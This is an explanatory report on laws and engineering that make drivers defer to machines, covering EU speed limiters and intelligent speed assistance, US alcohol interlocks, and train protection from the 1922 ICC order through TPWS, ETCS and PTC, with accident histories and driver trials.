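# What mandatory speed limiters, alcohol interlocks and automatic train protection teach about compelling people to defer to machines

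## What the three safeguards do and what the law demands

Speed limiters can keep a driver from going too fast, alcohol ignition interlocks can keep a person from driving drunk, and automatic train protection can keep a train from passing a red signal. Laws have required such devices for about a century. In 1922 American regulators ordered large railroads to fit equipment that could stop a train automatically. European law has capped the speed heavy lorries can reach since 1994, and most American states make at least some convicted drink-drivers prove they are sober before their cars will start. The newest of these laws covers ordinary motorists. According to the European Commission, every new car, van, lorry and bus in the European Union has had to carry a system that follows the local speed limit since 7 July 2024.

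### Speed limiters

The term "speed limiter" covers two quite different devices. A top-speed limiter holds a vehicle below one fixed speed. *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992), which now covers goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and all but the smallest buses, sets that speed at 90 km/h for goods vehicles and 100 km/h for buses. The limiter measures only the vehicle's own speed. When the vehicle reaches the set speed, the limiter holds the engine back, and pressing the pedal further has no effect. It has no information about the road, so it does not stop a lorry from doing 80 km/h through a village with a 50 km/h limit. One of the Council's main reasons for the rule was that an engine strong enough to haul a full load uphill can push the same lorry, on the flat, to speeds that do not suit its brakes and tyres.

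Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) tries to detect the speed limit of the road the car is on by reading signs with a camera, looking the road up on an electronic map, or both. The system compares this limit, which EU law calls the "perceived speed limit", with the speed on the speedometer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Every system must show the driver the limit, and the manufacturer must also include either a warning or a speed control.

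A warning can be a flashing symbol followed by a tone or a vibrating pedal, or an accelerator that pushes back against the foot. The tone comes later when the driver is only slightly over the limit. On a 50 km/h street, a driver holding a steady 52 km/h hears it after six seconds and a driver holding 65 km/h after three. It must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver. Speed control slows the vehicle by cutting engine power, starting within a second and a half of the vehicle going over the limit. In cars and vans it may also brake. The driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator harder.

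The system can misjudge the speed limit, and the European Commission's requirements allow for this. The system does not have to account for limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer. The owner's manual must explain that the driver remains responsible for keeping to the real limit, whatever the display shows.

### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a vehicle's ignition. Its threshold is a blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the mass of alcohol in a given volume of blood. US law expresses BAC as a percentage, so a driver at 0.08%, the legal limit in nearly every state, has 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

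An alcohol interlock estimates the driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample and stops the engine from starting if the estimate is above a set level. The driver blows into a mouthpiece, a sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and the device converts the reading at a fixed ratio. American practice assumes that 210 litres of breath contain as much alcohol as 100 millilitres of blood, though the true ratio varies from person to person. American programmes usually set the level at around 0.02%, far below the ordinary legal limit, because the aim is to keep convicted drink-drivers from driving after any real drinking.

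A sober friend could blow into the tube in the car park, or the driver could start sober and drink on the way. Interlocks therefore require further samples during the journey. *Mandating ignition interlocks*, a March 2026 summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, lists these retests as a condition of continued driving. If a driver fails one, the device records the failure, and many models sound the horn or flash the lights until the driver pulls over and switches off the engine. The device does not normally cut the engine itself, because a car that stops suddenly in fast traffic is dangerous.

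The interlock logs the time and result of each test, each retest the driver missed, and signs that somebody disconnected the power or started the car without giving a breath sample. A service centre downloads the log at regular visits and reports to the court or licensing office that supervises the driver, so someone who gets past the device may still have to account for it a month later.

### Automatic train protection

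A train at speed usually needs far more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead, so drivers rely on signals, and a driver who misses one may find out too late. Automatic train protection (ATP) is the general term for any system that automatically brakes a train when the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a stop signal. In its full form, the equipment on the train receives the position of the next stop signal and the speed that the track allows. It measures the train's speed and uses the distance left and the train's braking ability to calculate the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. If the train is going too fast, the system applies the brakes. *Train Protection Systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes this comparison of actual speed with safe speed as continuous. Most British main lines still use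 the simpler Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which makes the check only at selected places.

Positive train control (PTC), the American form of automatic train protection, has a wider function. The *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022), from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US regulator, lists four events that PTC must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering track where people are at work, and trains running over a switch left in the wrong position.

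PTC can only enforce what people have entered into it. The FRA describes a case in which a track worker asked for protection on the wrong main track. PTC would then stop trains short of the zone the dispatcher set up, but the track where the worker is standing would stay open. PTC also leaves some decisions about low speeds to the driver. Operating rules sometimes allow a train to pass a red signal at "restricted speed", slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see. PTC enforces only the upper limit of that speed, 15 or 20 mph depending on the railroad, and some trains have rear-ended others at lower speeds.

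### Inform, warn, resist, block

These devices can inform, warn, resist or block, in increasing order of authority over the driver. A device informs when it shows the driver a fact, such as the number 50 on an ISA display. It warns when it calls for attention in response to what the driver is doing but leaves the vehicle alone. It resists when it makes an action harder but still possible, like an accelerator pedal that stiffens at the limit. It blocks when the driver cannot carry on by any ordinary use of the controls, because the engine stays off, the lorry is held to 90 km/h or the train's brakes come on.

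The ranking depends on what the driver can do about the device, and only loosely on the hardware. ISA speed control cuts engine power just as a lorry's limiter does, but it belongs under "resist" because the driver can defeat it by pressing the pedal harder. An interlock changes rank during a journey. It can block a parked car from starting, but once the car is moving it can only warn and record. This seems to be because a parked car that will not start is safe, while a car that stops dead in traffic may not be. On railways, signalling mostly keeps other trains away from one that has stopped, so train protection can block at any speed.

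According to the Office of Rail and Road, British drivers can override train protection only after the signaller has expressly authorised them to pass the red signal or exceed the programmed speed. Strictly speaking, the final decision therefore rests with the signaller, who sits some distance from the cab, rather than with the machine.

### Duties to fit, to keep working and to obey

A device's design determines how much authority it has. Legislators decide separately what to demand of people, and they have three options. They can require somebody to install the device (the duty to fit), forbid anyone to disable it or run the vehicle without it (the duty to keep it working), or require the operator to do as it directs (the duty to obey). These duties often fall on different people.

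The duty to fit these safeguards falls mostly on companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires vehicle manufacturers to fit ISA. *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (1999) prohibit anyone from operating a train in Britain unless a train protection system is in service, but "operate" refers to the business that runs the train, so a driver does not come under the ban merely by driving. In the United States, Congress put the duty on the railroads in the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008.

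The duty to keep the device working more often applies to individuals. Under the U.S. Code's *Tampering with safety and operational monitoring devices*, a railway employee who disables a safety device can face a civil penalty, suspension from work or the loss of a licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, individuals are liable if they "willfully" disable a device or "knowingly" run a train with one disabled, but a railroad that runs such a train is liable whether or not it acted willfully or knowingly. Drafters may want to copy this distinction.

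The law rarely imposes a duty to obey these devices. The table lists the main laws, and its third column shows who has to defer to the device in practice, whether or not a statute requires it.

| Law | Who must fit the device | Who must yield to it | Can the operator switch it off? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on speed assistance, Regulation 2019/2144 | Makers of new cars, vans, lorries and buses | Nobody | Yes, but it comes back on at each start | A model that fails the requirements gets no approval for sale; the Regulation sets none for a driver who switches the system off |
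| EU rule on top-speed limiters, Directive 92/6 | Operators of goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and of most buses, who may not use them on the road without one | Drivers of those vehicles | No; military and emergency vehicles are exempt | Left to national law |
| US state interlock laws | Convicted drink-drivers who want to drive legally; seven states have no mandate | Anyone who starts the car | No | Varies by state; without the device, a driver under the mandate has no lawful way to drive |
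| US positive train control | The largest railroads on busy main lines that carry toxic-by-inhalation cargo, and railroads on main lines with regular intercity or commuter trains | Train crews | Not without permission; after a failure on the way, the train continues under a speed cap | Civil penalties for railroads; a civil penalty or disqualification for crew who disable or circumvent it |
| British train protection, Railway Safety Regulations 1999 | Train operators and infrastructure controllers, on most lines faster than 25 mph | Train drivers | Override only with the signaller's authority; a fault can be a defence for the company | A criminal offence |

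The American railway row comes closest to a plain duty to obey. The FRA warns engineers and conductors that they are liable for circumventing a PTC enforcement as well as for disabling the system. In the other rows where somebody has to yield, legislators required a machine and relied on it to compel the person. European law requires governments to keep lorries without a limiter off the road, but no directive requires drivers to defer to the limiter. They yield because they have no alternative.

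EU law on cars demands less. It requires that drivers be able to switch ISA off and to exceed the speed it prompts. Manufacturers must therefore fit the system, but drivers don't have to obey it, and they must still respect the posted limit. If the system misreads a sign, a driver who trusts the display and speeds can still be fined, but does nothing wrong by ignoring a mistaken warning. Newspapers that describe the ISA rule as a compulsory speed limiter are wrong on the point that matters most to motorists, because drivers can override the system.

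American interlock laws are also compulsory only in a qualified sense. By the IIHS's count, about half the states let convicted drink-drivers, including first offenders, drive during their licence suspension only if they use an interlock. But many offenders give up driving instead, or say they have, so far fewer people install interlocks than are convicted. Nevada and Rhode Island have no interlock mandate and instead require offenders without the device to join a programme that tests them for alcohol twice a day.

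Even people who write these rules can lose sight of the difference between requiring a device to be fitted and requiring drivers to obey it. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have exempted electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the top-speed limiter, because heavy batteries push them over the weight at which the duty begins. The Commission expected no conflict with road safety policy, partly because modern vans have ISA. That argument is weak, because ISA only advises and the driver can turn it off, whereas the limiter blocks higher speeds and cannot be turned off. The proposal may still be sensible, since these vans do the same work as diesel vans that never needed a limiter. The consolidated text of Regulation 2019/2144 from August 2026 does not include the matching amendment.

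A deference rule, meaning one that penalises or prevents a person's departure from a machine's decision, therefore covers only some of the mandatory devices: those in the lorry, the train and the convicted driver's car. Lawmakers assumed that when the person and the device disagree, the device is right often enough, and its mistakes do little enough harm, to justify doing without the person's judgement. That assumption looks safer for some devices than for others. A top-speed limiter has only to measure its own vehicle's speed, and train protection works from data that the railway itself produces. ISA has to interpret road signs in 27 countries, and it is the only device in the table that any driver may lawfully ignore. Whether lawmakers were right depends partly on the engineering and partly on what people did once the devices were in place.

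## Choosing how far a machine may overrule a train driver

Train protection can give a warning that the driver is able to cancel, or it can brake the train whatever the driver does. American regulators required the second design in 1922 but dropped the requirement two years later. Britain relied on a cancellable warning for some forty years before adding automatic braking that drivers cannot prevent.

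On 13 June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated American railroads, ordered 49 large railroads to fit automatic train-stop or train-control equipment to one long stretch of main line each by the start of 1925. *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922), a trade-press abstract, gives the ICC's reasoning that railroads had spent heavily on signals that showed drivers the state of the track ahead but had done very little to make drivers obey them. The railroads objected that no device was ready and that the money would do more good if spent on other safety works, including more signals. On the first point, the ICC had evidence from three installations. Inspectors had watched nearly 660,000 passages over trackside equipment, and the equipment had wrongly indicated a clear line 15 times.

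### The forestaller

The lasting dispute was about the forestaller, a button or lever that let a driver suppress the automatic brake before it came on. Two railroads out of Chicago already ran opposite designs, which *Four Recent Train Control Studies*, by Eck, Giles and colleagues, described later that year. On the Chicago & Eastern Illinois, a shoe on the locomotive slid over a metal ramp beside the track. When the signal ahead was at stop, the ramp carried no current, and the brakes came on unless the driver pressed a button. On the Rock Island line, the driver could not release the brakes once they had come on automatically and could only brake harder.

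The railroads' draft specification allowed forestalling, in which the driver suppresses the automatic brake, on the assumption that no alert driver would deliberately do so when there was danger. The ICC removed the provision, reasoning that it left everything dependent on the driver's judgement, even though the device was meant to remove that dependence.

The railroads asked again in 1924, and this time the ICC agreed. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) reprints much of the argument. Drivers sometimes have good reason to pass a signal at stop, such as when a colleague on the ground waves them on. Braking a long freight train automatically can be dangerous, as the employees' representatives and management agreed. An unwanted stop can also leave a train in a bad place. According to Eck, the first automatic stop in the United States, which the Pennsylvania Railroad tried in 1888,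 used a glass tube on the locomotive, designed to break if the train passed a signal at stop. Icicles in a tunnel broke the tube, the train stopped inside, and rescuers had some trouble getting the passengers out.

Commissioner McManamy, who sided with the majority, made the best case for the forestaller. Using it takes a deliberate act, so a driver who has collapsed, or who has lost the signal in fog, will not press the button, and the brake will still stop the train. A driver who does press it has shown that he knows about the danger and can be left to proceed with care. Commissioner Esch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that a forestaller "nullifies the essential purpose of the automatic device", because drivers often ran past stop signals and could now go on doing so. He added that the railroads' reasons were the same ones the Commission had unanimously rejected two years earlier.

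The majority relied on experience. The Chicago & Eastern Illinois had used a forestaller since 1914 and the Chesapeake & Ohio since 1917, and nobody had traced an accident to either. This is weak evidence, because the two installations covered only about 126 miles when the ICC made its first order. In the two years to March 1924, the ICC investigated 27 collisions in which drivers had missed or disobeyed signals on the country's roughly 41,500 miles of automatically signalled line. At that rate, the two railroads could have expected less than half of one such collision over the whole period even without a train stop. A clean record was therefore likely whether the forestaller was harmless or made the train stop useless.

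Some railroad officials conceded at the hearing that the forestaller might make drivers careless, though they wanted each railroad to decide for itself. In a speech the following year, reported in *A. H. Rudd Discusses Train Control at Philadelphia Engineers' Club*, the Pennsylvania's chief signal engineer said that a stop with a forestaller would catch a driver who had missed or misread a signal, unless the driver worked the forestaller "as a matter of habit". The Pennsylvania had just chosen that design anyway; speed control would have cost more. Rudd also worried that drivers might come to depend on the device. If it then failed at the critical moment, they would be worse off than without it.

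In June 1947 the ICC ordered extra protection wherever trains ran at 80 mph or more. *I.C.C. Holds Signal Hearing* reported that a railroad could comply by installing automatic stops, train control, or cab signals, which repeat the signal on a display in front of the driver. The ICC now accepted a device that only informs the driver as an alternative to one that blocks.

Rudd's second worry came true near Ripley, New York, on 8 February 1957. According to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Accident near Ripley, N. Y.* (1957), an inductor, an iron core wound with a coil, lay beside the track just before each signal. If the signal called for caution or a stop, the inductor triggered the brakes unless the driver pulled an acknowledging lever. A whistle then confirmed that he had prevented the braking. If he held the lever for more than 15 seconds, the brakes came on anyway, presumably so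 that nobody could wedge it in place.

A passenger train approached a yellow signal at 78 mph. The driver and his fireman both called out the signal, and the driver braked and seems to have pulled the lever. No whistle sounded. The fireman said the signal had just changed to green, which would explain the silence, and the driver agreed and sped up. The signal had not changed. Damp had seeped into the inductor's coil and short-circuited it, according to *ICC Reports on NYC Wreck*, although the inductor had passed a test three months earlier. The next signal was at stop, with low sun shining on it, and the crew understood their position only when they saw a freight train coming towards them on their track, on its way through a crossover. They hit it at 28 mph, and the driver died.

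The company required drivers to keep below 35 mph if the whistle failed to sound, until it worked again. But a green signal also produced silence, so the crew could mistake a dead inductor for a green signal. A safer design would have given a green signal its own sound. Rules and equipment had failed together before. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Accident near Council Bluffs, Iowa* (1943) attributed a rear-end collision to train control that did not work as intended and to operating rules that people neither enforced nor obeyed.

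### Britain's cancellable warning

A British government committee considered the same choice in 1922 and recommended equipment that acted only at signals. According to *Train Control Approved by the British* (1922), the committee analysed 193 accidents over ten years and judged that some form of train stop or control could have prevented or lessened 71 of them, but that only 3 needed speed control. It also doubted that speed control would work in Britain, where many freight trains had power brakes only on the locomotive. A check strict enough for such a train would needlessly slow an express.

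Most British railways then did little for a generation. After a collision at Harrow and Wealdstone killed 112 people in 1952, British Railways adopted the Automatic Warning System (AWS) as its national standard. Two magnets lie between the rails about 180 metres before a signal. The first is a permanent magnet, which sets off a receiver under the cab as the train passes. The second is an electromagnet, which is on only when the signal is green. If the receiver detects the second magnet, a bell rings in the cab and the driver does not have to do anything. Otherwise a horn sounds, and the emergency brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within two to three seconds. Pressing it silences the horn and turns a round indicator black and yellow as a reminder.

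AWS avoids the trap at Ripley. A green signal has its own sound, and the horn sounds if the electromagnet loses power. AWS also protects well against fog and driver illness, because the horn still sounds when fog hides the signal, and an unconscious driver can't silence it.

Its weakness is that it sounds the same horn for every signal except green. British main-line signals show green, two yellows, one yellow or red, in order of increasing urgency. A driver travelling at 60 km/h behind a slower train, past signals a kilometre apart, may hear the horn once a minute. Nearly every time, the right response is to press the button and carry on, perhaps a little slower. After some thousands of repetitions, the driver presses the button without considering what the signal showed. The system checks only that the button was pressed. Pressing it also stops the horn, which might otherwise have prompted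 the driver to think again.

On 5 October 1999 a driver who had qualified about two weeks earlier took a commuter train out of London's Paddington station. He cancelled the AWS horn as he approached a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, then passed the signal at about 41 mph, accelerating. His train hit an express head-on several hundred metres further on, killing 31 people, including both drivers. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. It stood on a gantry where it was hard to see, and the sun was low behind the train. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the driver probably believed he had a signal to proceed.

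McManamy had expected the automatic stop to catch drivers who failed to "observe or understand" a signal, because they would not forestall it. If Cullen was right, the crash is a direct counterexample. A driver who fails to observe a signal may well not forestall the stop, but one who misreads the signal, or presses the button from habit, makes the same movement as one who has read it correctly. An acknowledgement is therefore decent evidence that the driver is conscious but poor evidence of what the driver believes. The choice between a warning and a brake depends on which of these errors causes most of the accidents.

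### A brake at selected places

The rule that now requires automatic braking in Britain was already two months old when the trains collided. Its history starts with the crash near Clapham Junction in December 1988, when a wiring fault left a signal showing "proceed" with a train standing beyond it, and 35 people died. Automatic braking would not have prevented that crash, because the equipment takes its information from the signals. Rudd made a similar point in 1925 when he pointed out that train control does not protect anyone from the mistakes of the people who maintain it. The Clapham inquiry nevertheless recommended full automatic train protection across the network. British Rail tried it on two routes, but in the mid-1990s the government accepted advice that fitting it everywhere would cost far too much for the lives it would save.

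The railway then developed TPWS as a cheaper and more practical substitute. Engineers could add it to the AWS equipment already in the cabs, and they needed trackside parts only where an error was likely to be disastrous, mainly at signals protecting junctions, some sharp speed reductions, and the buffers at the ends of terminal platforms. A common European system was also on its way and would have made a purely British one obsolete. Railways finished fitting TPWS around the end of 2003. Full protection would have taken much longer, and in the meantime most trains would have had only the horn.

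TPWS uses two pairs of radio loops on the track. One pair, the train stop, lies at the signal and is live when the signal is red, so a train that passes over it then gets the emergency brake at any speed. The other pair, the overspeed trap, lies some distance before the signal. Its first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. The timer runs for just under a second on passenger trains, so loops 20 metres apart catch those going faster than about 46 mph. Freight trains brake less well, so their timer runs for about 1.2 seconds and the same loops catch them at 37 mph. One trap can therefore apply different limits to different trains, which deals with much of what worried the 1922 committee.

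The driver cannot cancel either brake application, but TPWS can only stop a train in time if it is slow enough when it reaches the trap. A train travelling at speed *v* that slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Suppose the trap lies 350 metres before the signal, there are 180 metres of clear track beyond it, the emergency brake slows the train at 1.2 m/s², and the brake takes two seconds to take effect. The train then has 530 metres in which to stop.

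- At 30 m/s (67 mph) it covers 60 metres before the brakes bite and 375 metres while slowing. It stops with 95 metres to spare.
- At 40 m/s (89 mph) it covers 80 metres and then needs another 667. It runs out of clear track while still doing about 23 m/s, or 51 mph.

This matches TPWS's reputation fairly well. The standard layout can stop trains travelling at up to about 75 mph, and an extra speed trap further from the signal raises that to about 100 mph. At the speed of the Ladbroke Grove train, the train stop alone would have halted it within roughly 180 metres of the signal, so TPWS would very probably have prevented that collision.

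Many signals on plain track also have no loops, so a driver who passes one of them at red and runs into the train ahead has had only the AWS horn as a warning. A driver can also go slowly over the trap and then speed up, which leaves only the train stop at the signal as protection. After about a minute the driver can release the brakes and move off. The rules require him to speak to the signaller first, but the original equipment did not check whether he had, and some drivers have reset it and gone on without doing so.

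### Supervising the whole journey

Full supervision monitors the train continuously rather than only at selected places. The two main versions are the European Train Control System (ETCS), which European railways are gradually installing, and American PTC. Both start from a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. An ETCS train receives this authority by radio or from transponders in the track, along with the speed limits and gradients on the way. In PTC, a computer on the locomotive usually holds a map of the line, works out the train's position from satellite signals and wheel rotation, and receives authorities and signal states by radio.

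The computer then calculates a braking curve, the highest safe speed at each point ahead. A train travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and slowing at 0.7 m/s², a firm but ordinary rate for a passenger train, needs 40² ÷ (2 × 0.7), or about 1,143 metres, to stop. The permitted speed at each point on the approach is therefore √(2 × 0.7 × distance left).

| Distance left | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
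|---|---|
| 1,143 m | 144 km/h |
| 800 m | 120 km/h |
| 500 m | 95 km/h |
| 200 m | 60 km/h |
| 50 m | 30 km/h |

The braking curve is steepest at the end. With 500 metres left, the train has used more than half its braking distance and may still be travelling at two-thirds of its original speed, so a driver who brakes a little late can feel comfortable until too little distance is left to stop.

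A working system must act earlier than the table suggests. If the brakes take three seconds to take effect, the train covers another 120 metres at full speed. Giving the driver five seconds' warning adds 200 metres, so the warning has to start nearly 1,470 metres before the stopping point. A 1% downhill gradient reduces the braking rate by about 0.1 m/s² and adds about 190 metres more. ETCS shows the driver the permitted speed as it falls. If the train goes slightly above it, a warning sounds, and if the excess grows, the computer applies the brakes. PTC similarly warns the crew before it makes a penalty application, a brake application that the driver cannot cancel once it has begun. Neither system intervenes if the driver brakes in good time.

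In ETCS and PTC, drivers can no longer prevent automatic braking by acknowledging a warning; they have to slow the train. The systems also partly answer the 1924 objection that automatic braking could not handle heavy freight trains on hills, because the computer calculates the braking curve from the length, weight and brakes of the particular train. If a crew or an office enters the wrong figures, the curve will be wrong.

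Full supervision doesn't stop everything. It usually can't detect a car stuck on a level crossing, and it enforces a wrong authority just as it does a right one, as in the FRA's example of the worker who asked for protection on the wrong track. It also needs working brakes. The New York subway uses a much older device that gives the driver no say, a metal arm that rises beside the track at a red signal and trips the brakes of a passing train. According to *New York City Transit Train Collision* (2025), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, somebody had cut out the brakes on a train's leading section, and the train then passed a red signal with the arm raised and hit another train.

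The largest gap that designers left on purpose is at low speed. When a signal fails, or a train has to close up behind another, someone must be able to move the train, but the system often lacks the information to calculate a braking curve. PTC can detect from the signalling that a section of track is occupied, but generally not where in the section the last wagon stands, so it enforces only the upper limit of restricted speed. A heavy freight train that slows at only 0.2 m/s² needs about 200 metres to stop from 20 mph. If the driver first sees the wagon at 150 metres, the train will hit it without ever exceeding the limit that PTC enforces. ETCS has comparable modes, in which the computer holds the train below a low ceiling and the driver watches the track. Both systems leave the driver alone to judge when to stop in the situations where the machine has the least information, and often the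 driver cannot see very far either.

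## Choosing how far a limiter may overrule a road driver

Train protection can overrule the driver because the railway sets the limits that the equipment enforces. Equipment in a car may get the limit wrong, and it cannot distinguish a driver accelerating out of danger from one who is late. European law requires that drivers can override intelligent speed assistance (ISA), but it lets a lorry's limiter prevent the driver from exceeding a set top speed.

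### What the EU rule allows

Article 6 of Regulation 2019/2144, which Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) reprint in *ISA Interface Study*, sets five minimum requirements. Three cover how the driver learns that the car is over the limit, where the system gets that limit, and the need to keep errors low in real driving. The other two, the override and the off switch, protect the driver's authority in different ways.

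The override lets the driver go faster for as long as they choose while the system stays on. The off switch isolates the system, or takes it out of service, but only until the next start. A driver who dislikes the system and makes two trips a day has to switch it off about 730 times a year, and the rule relies on some of these drivers not bothering.

The delegated regulation of 2021 lets manufacturers choose among four kinds of feedback: a sound, a vibrating pedal, a stiffening pedal and speed control. The first two only warn the driver, while the other two resist. A car that only beeps therefore satisfies the same law as one that slows itself down. A sound is usually the cheapest option for manufacturers because every car already has a loudspeaker.

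### Trials on the road

Researchers at the University of Leeds began comparing ISA systems with different degrees of authority in the late 1990s. In an early road trial, 24 drivers covered a route of about 67 km three times, once without ISA, once with a version they could switch on and off, and once with a binding version. The binding version cut high speeds most. When drivers had the switch, they tended to leave the system off where the traffic around them was speeding. But in the same project's simulator work, some drivers under binding control followed other cars more closely or pulled out into smaller gaps, perhaps out of frustration.

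The larger British trial, which Leeds led in the mid-2000s, tested only an overridable system. Its 79 drivers, some private motorists and some company drivers, each used a specially adapted car for six months. In the first month the system only recorded their driving. For the next four months it held the car to the local limit unless the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel or pushed the accelerator hard down. In the last month it was off again. Speeding fell and speeds varied less while the system was active, but drivers largely returned to their old speeds when it went off.

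Men, younger drivers and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode the limiter more than others did. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten, who analysed the speed data, concluded that drivers tended to override it on the roads where they perhaps needed it most. An overridable limiter therefore has the least effect on the drivers who cause the most concern. The pattern may well be worse among drivers in general, since the trial's participants were volunteers who had agreed to months of monitoring.

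Sweden ran a much bigger experiment between 1999 and 2002, when its road administration had ISA fitted to around 5,000 vehicles in four towns. Most were in Umeå, where the device gave a light and a sound. In Lund, nearly 300 cars had an accelerator that stiffened at the limit, and drivers used it for between about five months and a year. Speeds on Lund's main streets fell and became more uniform, while journey times hardly changed. Some drivers also came to rely on the pedal and forgot to check the speed limit when it was not working, a mild form of the dependence Rudd feared on the railways. The trial is poor evidence on which design is best, because each town had different roads and volunteers.

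Few trials have tested a binding system for long. The Dutch city of Tilburg ran one in 1999 and 2000. About 120 people each spent eight weeks driving a car that could not exceed the limit within one district, with a button for emergencies. The trial showed that ordinary people could tolerate such a car in a small area with low limits. It is much weaker evidence for nationwide use, where a binding system that misread a motorway limit as 30 would slow the car to that speed in front of fast traffic.

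### Which feedback drivers heed, and which they would keep

By 2020 the EU had decided to require ISA but had not yet specified what feedback it should give drivers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for road safety, commissioned Carsten and colleagues to compare five designs in the Leeds driving simulator. Thirty drivers, half of them women, drove the same 14 km route six times, first without ISA and then with each design in varying order. They could not switch ISA off. Recorded phone messages encouraged them to hurry, such as one from a courier who was nearing the driver's house and needed a signature.

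The stiff pedal normally needed a force of about 20 newtons. At the limit the force rose steeply, to as much as 60 newtons, then fell back to 30 once the driver had pushed through to 6% over the limit. Speed control made the accelerator stop responding at the limit. To override it, the driver had to stamp on the pedal, moving it at least 30% of its travel within a quarter of a second. The control then stayed off until the car was next within the limit.

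After each drive, the participants rated how annoying the design was from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very annoying), once as if they were alone and once as if they had a passenger.

| Feedback | Roads where average speed fell significantly | Annoyance, alone | Annoyance, with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 mph | +15.5 | +24.4 |
| Stiff pedal | None | +3.2 | −1.5 |
| Vibrating pedal | 30 and 40 mph | +22.3 | +23.3 |
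| Speed control with vibration | 20 and 30 mph | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Speed control alone | None | −3.5 | −13.3 |

The vibrating pedal slowed drivers most consistently and was also among the most annoying designs, probably because it continued until the driver slowed down. The sound became much more annoying with a passenger, who would hear that the driver was speeding. Drivers liked speed control best, and a passenger would not notice it.

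I would not read much into the speed results. No design cut average speed over the whole road by a statistically significant amount, but the drivers mostly kept to the limits even without ISA, and average speed is not a sensitive measure of a device that acts only on speeding drivers. The annoyance ratings matter more, because in a real car an annoyed driver can switch the system off. A design that looks weaker in a simulator can therefore do more good on the road. As an invented example, suppose a beep cuts speeding by 20% among drivers who leave it on, but half of drivers turn it off. The overall cut is about 10%. A gentler speed control that cuts speeding by 15% and that four in five drivers leave on would achieve 12%.

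On this basis Carsten and colleagues advised against the audible warning and against the vibrating pedal without speed control. The Commission allowed both a year later. ETSC has since complained that some of the technical standards under the 2019 regulation fell short because of industry pressure and claims that the technology was immature.

People who are asked about ISA in the abstract seem to want something milder. Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, surveyed 286 licensed drivers in California, who strongly preferred advisory or supportive systems that they could override, rather than full automatic control. Many worried about losing their autonomy. This is compatible with the Leeds finding, because the speed control that those drivers liked also had an override. Drivers seem to accept a machine that acts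 on the car, provided that they can overrule it and it doesn't annoy them with repeated prompts.

### Why lorries differ

A lorry driver cannot override the 90 km/h limiter, and this is easier to justify than a binding ISA would be. The limiter has no signs to misread, and it never slows a lorry below a normal motorway speed. A driver who cannot overtake can drop back. A lorry at 90 km/h also has about a third less kinetic energy than the same lorry at 110 km/h.

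The drawback is a fixed difference in speed between lorries and other traffic. Where cars may travel at 130 km/h, a car at that speed closes on a lorry limited to 90 km/h at about 11 metres per second. If the lorry pulls out when the car is 100 metres behind, the car's driver has about nine seconds to slow down.

Two lorries with the same limiter setting can differ in speed by 2 km/h, because the limiter calculates speed from the turning of the wheels and a new tyre covers 2% or so more ground per turn than a worn one. Suppose a lorry at 90 km/h overtakes one at 88, both are 16.5 metres long, and the driver leaves 25 metres before pulling out and again before pulling in. The lorry needs about two and a half minutes and 3.7 km of road to gain the necessary 83 metres, while cars queue behind it. If the driver could briefly do 100, the same manoeuvre would take 25 seconds. A German appeal court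 held in 2008 that an overtaking lorry should take no more than about 45 seconds, and a driver already at the limiter's maximum speed can comply only by passing something considerably slower.

Some evidence suggests that differences in speed are themselves dangerous. The Commission's research centre reported that roads with a wide spread of speeds had more crashes, according to the record of a UN working party on vehicle automation reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. It concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of some. That counts against capping only lorries, though the finding is a correlation and must be weighed against the reduction in crash energy from the cap. Capping vehicles near the top of the normal speed range avoids most of the problem. In its response to the Commission's mid-point report on road safety, ETSC (2026) wants vans below 3.5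 tonnes limited to 130 km/h, which would create no difference in speed on roads with a limit of 130 or less.

Even on motorways, the cap can be higher than the legal limit. The legal limit for heavy lorries on German motorways is 80 km/h, but a driver can travel for hours at the limiter's maximum of 90 km/h.

### Is a limiter that drivers cannot switch off coming by 2030?

In July 2026, several newspapers and websites reported that the European Commission wants to go well beyond today's ISA. Hughes (2026), relaying the *Daily Mail* in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit*, described a satellite-based system that would hold cars to the limit whatever the driver did, possibly as early as 2030. Petrík (2026), in the Slovak article *Pípanie bola len predohra* ("The beeping was only a prelude"), wrote that the Commission was reportedly considering a speed assistant that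 could reduce engine power.

The Commission's stated plans are more modest. According to ETSC's response, the Commission's mid-point report commits it to guidance for governments on managing speed, faster deployment of advanced safety systems, and an evaluation of the vehicle safety regulation in 2027. The list does not include a limiter that drivers cannot override. ETSC would probably have mentioned one, since the UN record shows its representative arguing for systems that technically enforce the limits they detect. But ETSC wrote in May, two months before the press reports, so its list cannot rule out a later idea.

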